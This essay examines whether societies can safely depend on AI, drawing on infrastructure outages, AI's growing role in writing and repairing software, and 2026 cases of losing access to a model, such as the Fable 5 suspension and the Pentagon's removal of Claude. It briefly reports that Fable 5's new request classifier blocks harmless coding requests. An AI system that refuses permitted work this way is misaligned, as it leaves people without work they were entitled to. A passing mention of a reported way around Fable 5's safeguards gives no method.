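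Repair worked for the grid as a whole, although it took most of a day and some of the equipment needed for it failed at the first attempt. The official investigators want to make repair more dependable. Digital Substation, a trade publication, lists compulsory black-start tests every three years among the measures in their report. Such tests are needed because a plant that is supposed to be able to start itself may fail to do so in a real blackout.

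### Paper boarding passes

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. Its software runs deep inside the operating system to detect attacks, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. As with electricity, the share is a poor measure of the damage, since many of these machines belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters.

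CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that could no longer start couldn't download a correction. In many cases a technician had to start the machine in a stripped-down mode, delete one file and restart it. Each repair took minutes, so repairing thousands of computers took days. Technicians also needed a 48-digit recovery key for each encrypted machine, and some companies had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too. Six days after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97% of its Windows installations were working again.

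In the meantime, many organisations went back to paper. Airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand. Doctors in England, whose appointment and records system had failed, used paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. This kept urgent work going, but less urgent work suffered. Some American hospitals, for example, postponed operations and appointments that could wait.

Other services had no manual fallback, or none that could handle the volume. The British channel Sky News went off the air for several hours. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and its disruption continued long after its main competitors had largely recovered. It put the cost at $500 million. Delta had trouble with the program that matches crews to flights. Employees can check in passengers by hand, but even a large team can't quickly reassign thousands of pilots and cabin crew that way when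 they are in the wrong cities and close to their legal limits on working hours.

Manual workarounds seem to work best when staff can handle cases one at a time. They work badly when each decision affects many others, as in crew scheduling, because the difficulty grows much faster than the number of flights. The same is probably true of AI. A hospital that lost its AI could ask a doctor to read the most urgent scan, whereas a delivery company that used AI to plan ten thousand connected routes might have no useful way to plan a few of them by hand.

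### The outages of November 2026

A series of similar failures occurred in November 2026. On 13 November, PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s Outlook Outage Exposes Tech Dependencies CFOs Aren’t Pricing In* (2026) reported a worldwide failure of Outlook, Microsoft's email service. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Brett Goldstein lists failures at Microsoft 365 (the office package that includes Outlook), the payroll company Workday, the bank Chase and United Airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, stopped every departure in the country for four hours.

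An office that loses email can telephone, or use another company's messaging service if its staff and customers already have accounts. An airline has no second air traffic system, but it can manage that dependence by keeping aircraft on the ground, which turns a possible danger into a delay. Some uses of AI could be paused in the same way. A bank that loses the AI it uses to assess loans can stop lending for a few days, but an intensive care ward can't stop treating patients.

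Goldstein reports that, according to the organisations, none of the failures was an attack. The causes they gave were a months-old fix, the installation of a router, a software bug and a disaster-recovery test. The last of these shows that adding fallbacks also adds risk, because organisations have to test them, and a test on a live system can bring it down.

When Goldstein ran technology for the city of Chicago and later for a hedge fund, he let other organisations install new software updates first, in case the updates broke something. He thinks waiting is now too risky for companies, because attackers use AI to find flaws and exploit them within days. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November. Installing updates at once risks a failure like CrowdStrike's, but waiting leaves known flaws unfixed. Goldstein is arguing for more spending on reliability, and he doesn't measure how often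 either problem occurs. If he is right, AI may make ordinary computer systems less reliable even for organisations that don't use it.

### Electricity has no substitute either

These cases raise an objection to the first premise. Nobody in Madrid could replace the grid on the afternoon of the blackout, and very few could bypass it for long. A hospital's diesel generator keeps the ventilators running, but no city has enough generators for its homes, trains, shops and factories. Modern societies have no full substitute for electricity, yet they live with their dependence on it by making failures rare, keeping reserves, repairing the grid quickly and regulating the companies that run it.

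Read literally, the premise survives, because it requires only one of the three routes, and engineers could repair the grid. But repair gave most people no help during the first hours, since a grid that comes back at midnight doesn't run the lift at noon. The premise also leaves out prevention, which does much of the work for electricity. A rough formula shows how much this matters:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = \text{failures per year} \times \text{hours per failure} \times \text{harm per hour}$$

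Reliability reduces how often a service fails, while fallbacks reduce how long failures last and how much harm they do per hour. For example, a service with no bypass might fail once in twenty years, for 15 hours, and do 100 units of harm an hour. Its expected harm is 0.05 × 15 × 100, or 75 units a year. A second service might fail ten times a year, for two hours each time, with a manual backup that cuts the harm from 100 units an hour to 10. Its expected harm is 10 × 2 × 10, or 200 units a year. The service with no bypass does less harm on average because it fails so rarely.

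The formula counts every hour without service equally, so it makes the first service look better than it is. Food spoils, batteries run down and generators run out of fuel, so one 15-hour power cut is worse than 15 one-hour cuts. The objection is still strong. If people can safely depend on electricity even though it is hard to replace or bypass, then being hard to replace or bypass is not enough to make dependence on AI a special case. AI might become another utility that governments regulate for reliability.

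Like electricity, AI has a vast range of uses and is hard to store. A supplier can store gas in caverns in summer for use in winter, but an AI provider cannot store answers to questions that customers have not yet asked. However, the work AI has already done remains usable, so software it wrote will still run if the AI becomes unavailable. For many users, the first hours without AI would probably be far less disruptive than the first hours without power, and the harm would build up later, as faults appeared that nobody could fix.

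Failures can also spread less easily between AI systems than across a power grid. Spanish and Portuguese generators shared one connected network, so the collapse shut down nearly all of them within seconds. Copies of an open-weight model on computers in different buildings have no such physical connection, although they may share a supplier, a flaw or a power supply. But AI models are less interchangeable than electricity. A kettle works equally well on power from France or Morocco, while a customer who changes AI models has to check that the new one does the job.

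Regulation also differs. In most rich countries, electricity network companies have a legal duty to connect customers, and a regulator supervises how they do it. AI providers generally have no comparable duty and can retire a model or drop a customer if the contract allows it. Lawmakers could impose a similar duty on AI providers, as they did for electricity, so the difference is a reason for new rules rather than evidence that AI is a different kind of technology.

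### People who still know how

A defender of Kaminov has a good reply about the formula's middle term, hours per failure. The Iberian blackout was tolerable because engineers were able to end it. They had plans for a dead grid, understood the equipment and tried again when the first attempts failed. If nobody had known how to restore power, the hours per failure would have had no clear upper limit, and even a very low failure rate would have been little reassurance. On this view, people can safely do without a substitute for electricity because they have kept the ability to restore it. They could lose that ability if AI came to diagnose the faults, choose the switching sequence and write the instructions.

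At present, AI's physical dependence on the electricity grid is mostly one-way, since engineers restarted grids for decades before large language models existed. If grid operators came to need AI for a restart, each system would need the other. A control room that reached its AI over the internet would need working data centres and telephone networks to restore the power that both rely on. Telecommunications companies have already faced a similar problem. In 2022, staff at the Canadian operator Rogers struggled to repair a network that they needed for the repair.

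The reply doesn't require people to do everything by hand. No one could have stopped a collapse that took 27 seconds. According to heise online, one of the faults the investigators found was that staff operated some voltage-control equipment manually, which was far too slow. The investigators want more automation there. People can still repair a more automated system as long as engineers can understand the automatic equipment and restart it when it fails.

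So the comparison with electricity answers Kaminov only while people can repair the important systems, including AI itself, without the AI that has failed. The black-start tests proposed for every three years would be a cheap way to check this for the grid, because operators who use AI could run one with the AI switched off and see whether they can restore power.

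## Whether AI is becoming the means of running and repairing everything else

Kaminov's second premise is that AI is becoming the means by which people manage their other systems. This premise is partly about the present, unlike his forecast of a withdrawal shock, so there is some evidence to check it against.

### What counts as a cognitive layer

A cognitive layer is always a means of understanding, running and repairing particular systems. An AI that locates faults in a telephone network is a cognitive layer for that network, but not for the hospital next door if the hospital's staff never use it.

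Supporting other systems does not set AI apart, because all infrastructure does that. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) gives the example of electricity, which makes modern housing, factories and communications possible. An engineer may lose the use of her test equipment in a power cut, but she never relied on electricity to work out which cable was broken. AI that serves as a cognitive layer does some of that diagnosis, so losing it can leave people with good tools but unable to identify the fault.

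Two recent papers define the term *cognitive infrastructure* differently. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, the software engineering researcher Ina Schieferdecker (2026) uses it for the technical, organisational and institutional resources that supply services such as planning and problem-solving in reusable form. She compares it to cloud computing. Companies that once had to own computers now rent computing power, and they can similarly rent some kinds of thinking that they used to hire people to do. In *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva (2025) uses the term for systems that filter and transform information before a person becomes aware of it. His examples include search engines, recommendation systems and language models.

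Schieferdecker's definition is about supply and Riva's is about perception, so both cover systems that have little to do with repair. An AI that writes advertisements fits Schieferdecker's definition, and a video site's recommendations fit Riva's, but a country could lose both and still repair its power stations. Evidence that AI is widespread or influential therefore doesn't establish premise 2. Some systems fit all three definitions. Suppose a telephone company rents a model that sorts ten thousand alarms and shows its engineers the five most urgent. The company is renting a cognitive service, the model filters what the engineers see, and they use the result to repair the network.

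Riva also draws on the old observation that people hardly notice infrastructure until it breaks. He proposes experiments in which researchers let people get used to an AI system, then alter or remove it and watch how their performance changes. If he is right, an organisation may not be able to list everything it depends on until something fails. A Canadian telephone company learned this in 2022 from a failure that did not involve AI.

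### The Rogers outage

At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, which runs mobile, telephone and internet networks across Canada, deleted a filter from some of its routers, the machines that direct data through a network. They were tidying up the routers' settings during the sixth stage of a seven-stage upgrade. The filter had limited how much routing information these routers passed to the core routers at the centre of the network. Without it, the core routers received more than they could process, and within about 15 minutes they stopped carrying traffic.

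Rogers ran its mobile and fixed-line services through the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost both. The outage also hit electronic payments, hospitals and government offices. Many people could not reach the emergency number, 911, because the radio masts were still working. Most phones therefore stayed connected to the Rogers network, which could not carry the call, instead of switching to a rival's.

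Telephone companies use a *management network* to reach distant equipment when something goes wrong. Rogers's management network ran over the core network that had just failed, so technicians had to travel to routers they would normally have reached from a desk. Its operations centre had no backup connection through another company, and most of its staff relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, so managers struggled to assemble the repair team. Rogers had a few SIM cards from other operators, but it had to send more to its remote sites by hand, starting nearly five hours into the outage.

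The technicians took about 14 hours to find the cause. At first, they could not read the failed routers' error logs. Rogers had also made several changes that night, so it was hard to know which one to undo, and the technicians initially focused on the core routers that had crashed instead of the ones sending them too much data. After finding the cause, they let phones reconnect gradually, since millions of phones trying to register at once could have overloaded the network again. Grid operators similarly reconnect customers in small blocks during a black start. Services returned over the evening and night, and the outage ended at about 7:00 the next morning, 26 hours after the deletion.

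Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, blamed the Rogers outage on the lack of a limit on how much routing data the core routers would accept, and on the way Rogers assessed risk. Rogers had initially rated the upgrade as high risk, but its algorithm lowered the rating when earlier stages went well. By the sixth stage the rating was "low", which exempted the change from laboratory testing and senior approval. The review did not fault the design of the core network, since many large operators also use a shared core.

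The consultants also found that the outage lasted longer because the management network depended on the core. Rogers has since built a separate management network, bought backup connections from other companies and given SIM cards to more of its staff. The regulator, the CRTC, accepted in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers had dealt with the cause.

Circular dependence is easier to see as a diagram. Draw an arrow from each system to whatever people need in order to repair it. If the arrows lead back to where they started, the dependence is circular:

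$$\text{core network} \rightarrow \text{management network} \rightarrow \text{core network}$$

A single alternative at any point in a circular dependence is enough to break it, and that alternative may be cheap. SIM cards from rival carriers would have let the Rogers team talk to one another from the first hour, and a backup connection would have let them reach the routers. Circular dependence is therefore dangerous mainly when nobody has noticed it. Rogers had too few of those SIM cards when the outage began, even though its business continuity team trained every year.

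A telephone company that needed AI in a distant data centre to diagnose its faults would also have this kind of circular dependency. Its engineers could avoid it by keeping a copy of an open-weight model on a computer in the operations centre, or by being able to read the logs themselves.

The comparison with Rogers is limited, though, because its engineers lost access to the equipment but still knew how it worked. Diagnosis took more than half of the 26 hours, and engineers now increasingly give that work to AI. A team that had handed all of it to AI might have reached the routers and opened the logs without knowing what to look for.

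### Software has gone furthest

Software runs inside almost every other system, so an AI that people needed to maintain software would come close to Kaminov's cognitive layer. Software companies have adopted AI faster than most other companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

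Anthropic sells Claude, so it is not a typical employer. Reported shares of AI-written code are lower elsewhere, but those figures are also older. Fortune (2026) reported in January that, according to a study in *Science*, AI wrote about 29% of the functions in the programming language Python that American programmers uploaded to GitHub, a code-sharing site. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30%. Anthropic reports that the proportion of GitHub projects with signs of AI coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, so both shares have probably risen.

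The share of code that AI writes measures how much AI is used, but it can be a poor guide to dependence. Finished code runs without the AI that wrote it, and engineers who understand the code can repair it without AI, even if they typed little of it. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, and the company's definition of good code includes being clear enough for another engineer to build on. But one employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one remark, but it matches what Kaminov fears and comes from a company that knows AI unusually well.

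AI may also change how programmers understand their code. Schieferdecker cites a survey of professional developers in which 82% said they were spending less time writing code, and work was shifting towards checking what AI had written. Checking code keeps people familiar with it, but probably less so than writing it. She also cites a study of 304,362 AI-written changes to GitHub projects, which found 484,606 problems. Nearly nine in ten were "code smells", or awkward structure that makes a program harder to maintain, and about a quarter of all the problems were still there in the latest version. Whoever maintains the software next, with or without AI, will inherit many of these problems. But the figures don't show that AI makes software harder to repair, because human programmers leave awkward code too.

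### AI as the engineer on call

Large online services employ reliability engineers to find out why systems fail and get them working again. AI now does some of this repair work. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a colleague's message about 44 tests that were not running. He would once have spent an hour investigating, but he asked Claude, which traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning.

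In a more impressive example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of the company's model-training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure one responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days of work.

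The company's own reliability staff are more guarded. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London software conference, Alex Palcuie calls AI superhuman at reading logs but says it still struggles to tell causes from coincidences. In one example, reported in a summary of the talk on daily.dev, a cache (a store of results for reuse) had broken, and Claude mistook the problem for a shortage of computing capacity. Adding machines would not have fixed the cache. Palcuie also says Claude lacks the knowledge of a system's history that long-serving engineers have, and concludes that companies should keep training people for the job.

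Palcuie's job includes repairing Claude when Claude is down, so Anthropic has the most literal form of the circular dependence that Kaminov worries about. For now, human engineers break that circle. Anthropic could perhaps also use a competitor's model, but Palcuie's account suggests that no current model could do the whole job.

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and other reliability engineers at Google, comes closest to saying that people can no longer manage without AI. It argues that traditional manual practices are becoming unsustainable. Some organisations want AI to make their programmers up to four times as productive, but human reviewers can't read code four times as fast, and the resulting systems are becoming too complex for the usual responses to failure. This is a forecast from a company that builds AI, and it concerns the amount of work more than its difficulty. Even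 so, it describes how people could come to depend on AI without forgetting how to do the work themselves.

### Other companies and networks

Outside software, the evidence for premise 2 is much weaker. The US Census Bureau put the share of American firms using AI at 22% in July 2026. That figure covers every kind of use, so a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as a water company that finds leaks with AI.

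Telephone networks are a more relevant case. The consultancy Xona Partners noted that operators had begun to use AI to predict congestion, detect attacks and automate maintenance, including troubleshooting. It thought this raised questions about the data and reasoning behind automated decisions. But it did not measure how common these uses were, and it did not name AI as a cause of the Rogers outage or as something missing from the repair.

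In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (November 2026), Johnny Yu of the research company IDC says AI is still usually an accelerator and not a core part of how applications work, so after a disaster he would stabilize a company's other critical services first. Todd Thiemann of Omdia, another research company, says the "minimum viable company", the smallest set of systems a business needs to keep operating, may now include AI models and the data they use. Both analysts mostly discuss restoring AI itself, whereas a company would need a cognitive layer in Kaminov's sense to restore its other systems.

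Yu also says that companies that intend to rely deeply on AI have few ways to guarantee that it stays available. A company can keep copies of its prompts and the AI's earlier answers, but it can't produce new answers while the service is down. This is compatible with his earlier remark about most companies today, because the companies he describes here are a minority, though one that may grow.

### Using AI for a repair and needing it

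Most of this evidence shows people using AI to repair things faster, while Kaminov's argument requires that they could not manage otherwise. Suppose a repair takes T<sub>AI</sub> hours with AI and T<sub>people</sub> hours without it, and people can wait L hours before the failure does serious harm. Engineers have a reason to use AI whenever it is quicker. They need it only when

$$T_{\text{AI}} \le L < T_{\text{people}}$$

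In Anthropic's example, T<sub>AI</sub> was two hours and T<sub>people</sub> would have been two to three days. A three-day delay in training a model costs money, but the company could survive it, so AI was an accelerator there. If the same fault had hit an emergency telephone line, where people might be able to wait only three or four hours, AI would have been a necessity, even if the engineers were equally skilled. The deadline therefore partly determines whether a use of AI amounts to dependence, and a survey of how many firms use AI can't capture that.

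An accelerator can also become a necessity. T<sub>people</sub> rises if engineers lose practice or if the systems become more complicated. Even if it stays the same for each fault, faults can start arriving faster than the available people can fix them. For example, a team might be able to fix 50 faults a week by hand and 200 with AI, while 120 new ones arrive. The team keeps up with AI, but without it the backlog grows by 70 a week and passes 3,600 within a year, even though any engineer on the team could fix any single fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this kind of problem.

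However, losing AI would probably also reduce the number of new faults, because AI writes much of the new code. If new faults fell from 120 a week to 40, the same team could repair them by hand. Companies might release fewer features for a while, which would be unpleasant but not a collapse. Flaws already in the software would remain. Anthropic says that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in widely used systems within weeks, and that defenders now struggle to repair flaws as fast as they find them. If one country or company lost its AI and attackers elsewhere kept theirs, the unrepaired flaws would become much more dangerous.

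Some of what AI repairs is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error in Anthropic's services by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without AI, Anthropic would have kept running its services with those errors, as it had before. It would have missed an improvement, but that doesn't show that the company can't do without AI.

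Nearly all these examples lack a measured T<sub>people</sub>. Anthropic's figures of two to three days and four years are both estimates for work that nobody did by hand. Riva's method of withdrawing the AI and observing what happens would provide a measurement, and companies could apply it by timing some of their own repair teams as they work without AI.

### Writing, calculators and specialists

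Even if people came to need AI for repairs, that dependence might not be new. Kaminov himself accepts that writing and calculators took over mental work without making people unintelligent. An essay from the Russian International Affairs Council argues instead that people eventually lose any intellectual skill they hand to a machine, such as mental arithmetic or reading a map. If so, people were losing skills this way long before AI, which weakens the case for treating AI as different.

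Writing may be the hardest of these changes to reverse. No modern state could rely on officials' memories for its laws, debts and land titles, and none keeps trained memorisers as a backup. People can live with this dependence because documents stay readable after their authors die, anyone who can read can copy them, and no supplier can withdraw writing from a country.

A bank that lost its computers could not go back to clerks with ledgers either, because it could never hire enough clerks to handle today's volume of transactions. Computers are also needed to make more computers, since engineers use them to design new processors and nobody could lay out the billions of components by hand. This dependence is manageable because computers are numerous and mostly separate, so working ones are nearly always available to repair or replace those that fail. Even the faulty CrowdStrike update disabled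 less than 1% of Windows machines. Depending on a technology for its own repair is therefore not unique to AI, and it need not be a disaster.

Kaminov's argument is hardest to defend when AI is compared with human specialists. Most people can't repair a boiler, interpret a scan or check a surgeon's reasoning, and it takes years to train someone who can. A town that depends on two water engineers already has a cognitive layer, made up of those engineers. If an AI takes over diagnosing faults in the pumps, the mayor still relies on an expert she can't check.

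Specialists do differ from AI in how people can lose them. Engineers fall ill, resign and retire at different times, and they usually train successors. They can also drive to a pumping station during a blackout. Thousands of towns, however, might rent the same AI model from one provider, which could cut them all off at once. It would be new for specialist judgement to be supplied like a utility, from a few places and on terms that the supplier can change. A town running a small open-weight model on its own computer would be much closer to the old situation, though the model still could not go to the pumping station.

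Riva considers a similar objection, that libraries, newspapers and broadcasters also selected what people knew. He replies that no single feature of AI is new, but that the combination is, because AI works continuously, adapts to each person and connects areas of life that used to be separate. This is a reasonable argument that AI may shape opinions in new ways, but it has less bearing on whether people can do without AI. For that question, the important combination is that AI provides expertise and is supplied centrally.

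### Whether AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), give a more general reason to doubt premise 2. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products each happen at their own pace. A new model may pass a medical exam within months of its invention, but passing is weak evidence that it is useful in a clinic. They expect adoption to trail what the technology can do by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators slow it down. Those fields include much of what Kaminov has in mind, such as hospitals and power grids.

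On this view, AI would become a cognitive layer slowly, if at all, and people would have time to decide which fallbacks to keep. The low share of firms using AI and Yu's description of AI as an accelerator are both consistent with this. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophic risks from AI, which is close to what Kaminov wants.

The best answer to them is that AI can reach a cautious institution through its software. A hospital may take twenty years to let AI make diagnoses, but it buys its records system from a company that may face far fewer obstacles to using AI. If that company writes and repairs its programs with AI, the hospital depends on AI for repairs even if none of its doctors ever uses it. Adoption in software has been fast, and the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes rose from almost nothing to four-fifths in about fifteen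 months. Anthropic is an extreme case, and suppliers of safety-critical software often have to satisfy regulators too, so this indirect dependence may be more limited than it looks. But a regulator who counted only the AI tools used inside hospitals would miss it entirely.

A normal technology can spread slowly, follow familiar economic patterns and still become something people can't do without. *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal, and electricity has no full substitute. Slow adoption may even make the dependence harder to notice, because the engineers who once did the repairs without AI will retire one at a time over thirty years.

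## Replacing one AI model or provider with another

Customers who lose an AI model can often rent another, and in 2026 several had to consider switching. A government order made Anthropic suspend its two newest models in June. The Pentagon spent most of the year removing Anthropic's models from its own systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in August that it would cut off a popular coding tool. Other AI was still for sale in each case, so these cases test Kaminov's third premise, that no good fallback remains, only for the loss of one model or provider.

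### Fable 5, suspended after three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. After learning of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government placed both models under export controls on 12 June. These controls restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners.

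The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. It did not bar Americans, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If Anthropic had already known which customers were American, it might have kept serving them, so the order alone does not explain why everyone lost access.

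Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, then ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. Willison (2026) records in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a request first failed at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order. He got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, and so did its competitors'.

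Many programmers could have replaced Fable 5 that evening by changing the model's name in their software and accepting somewhat weaker answers. That is about as easy as replacement gets, but it is a very weak test of how hard AI is to replace. The model was three days old, so few users can have depended on it, and most could go back to whatever they had used the week before. An overnight suspension of a model that thousands of companies had built into their products would be a much better test.

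Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. If that is right, its users had no equal replacement, although they too had only three days to come to rely on it.

Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of directly from Anthropic also lost access to it. Buying one model from several sellers helps if a seller's service breaks down, but not if the model itself is withdrawn.

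On 26 June, the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners.

Fable 5 also returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Customers who had tested Fable 5 in June therefore had some reason to test it again in July. While it was unavailable, they could not restore access themselves, because only Anthropic could change the safeguards and only the government could lift the order. They could only wait or use something else.

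### The Pentagon without Claude

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 and had built a good deal of software around it. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign firms.

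The best single date for this designation is 3 March 2026, although news reports give several. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the formal determination that day, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, uses that date in one of its orders. Hegseth and President Trump had announced the designation on 27 February, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), counts the actions of that day as part of the designation too. The letter reached Anthropic on 4 March, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. The Pentagon confirmed the designation to the press on 5 March, as Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), which probably explains why some accounts give that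 day.

A Pentagon memo of 6 March ordered commanders to remove Claude within 180 days, by 2 September, according to CBS News in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, as well as contractors' work for the department. Commanders could ask for an exemption only for critical activities with "no viable alternative".

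In early March, the Pentagon had no ready alternative to Claude on its classified networks, because Anthropic was the only company whose models ran there. OpenAI, Google and xAI all sold capable models, but the department had to approve and install them before it could use them on those networks. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving military operations in Iran off Claude, Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

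Some staff bypassed AI in the meantime. An official quoted in a Reuters report in Military Times said that people were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in tools like Microsoft Excel. The official called the change wasteful, but nobody seems to have measured how much slower the work became.

According to the same report, the department had to replace more than the model. Programmers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Developers expected to lose the agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) they had made to sift through large amounts of data. The Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting run by Palantir, used many prompts (written instructions to a model) and automated workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts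 of its software.

New systems also needed certification before they could run on classified or military networks. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. A second contractor said it could take months.

The change was faster than Saunders expected, but slower than the order required. On 10 September, the department's research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the move was about 90% complete and would be finished by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, about seven months (213 days) after the memo and 33 days after the deadline, the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Saunders may have overestimated the time needed for certification, or the department may have shortened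 its usual checks. The second explanation is plausible because Vincent calls the migration "fast-tracked".

Michael's claim that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago" is harder to accept. According to a BBC report that the Polish broadcaster TVN24 summarises in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and gathering intelligence in the week before the October announcement. They also described Claude as part of Maven, where it and other language models helped to identify possible targets.

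Continued use elsewhere in the department would fit Michael's figure of 90%, since a tenth of the work had yet to move. The accounts conflict over Maven. Palantir may have added other models by the summer but left Claude available beside them, which would reconcile the accounts, but this is a guess. Neither side's evidence is strong, because Michael was defending a policy he helped carry out and the BBC's sources were anonymous. The October end date is fairly secure, but it is uncertain whether Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier.

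Seven months is probably longer than the technical work alone would require, because many of the people responsible for the move did not want to make it. Some staff delayed because they were still using Claude to build workflows, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle.

On the other hand, the department could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements, so it never had to do without a model altogether. A simple formula shows why this mattered:

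$$\text{time without a model} = \max(0,\ \text{time to replace it} - \text{notice})$$

The department had 180 days' notice and needed 213, so it would have faced a 33-day gap if it had not missed its own deadline. If Claude had disappeared with as little warning as Fable 5, the same preparations would have left a gap of about seven months, during which many more people would have been working in Excel. An emergency would presumably have made everyone hurry, so the gap might have been shorter.

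The department views the new models favourably, at least officially. Michael said that Maven's users liked recent versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In the spring, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. New versions came out between the two statements, so both could be right about what they saw, but neither gave measurements.

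Michael also said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He argued that any single supplier might fall behind, because the industry's leader changes every month. The department now has agreements with several suppliers, which should make the next replacement easier because at least some of the alternatives will already have approval to run on its networks.

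The Pentagon's case rested partly on the fear that a model could be withdrawn. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The Pentagon had evidently also recognised Kaminov's point that a customer has only permission to use a model, and it accepted seven months of disruption partly to avoid a sudden loss of access later.

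### The Cursor cut-off that did not happen

Cursor is a program in which developers write code with help from several companies' AI models. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Its agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, and said it would supply no new models to Cursor in the meantime.

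OpenAI's decision to end Cursor's access to its models looked likely to have a small effect. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, International Business Times Australia reported in *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers who wanted those models could have connected Cursor to their own OpenAI account or used the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud service. Tom Brown, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, said his company would keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, Engadget reported in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

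A share of traffic, like a share of spending, is an imperfect measure of the harm. If developers kept OpenAI's models for problems that other models could not solve, losing that 5% would do disproportionate harm. But Cursor's design made replacement unusually easy, since users already had several companies' models in the same program and could choose another from a menu.

In the end nobody had to. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that the deal keeps OpenAI's models in the product, now called Grok Build, and adds the newer GPT-6 family. The deal also includes stronger protections covering how customers may use the models and their output.

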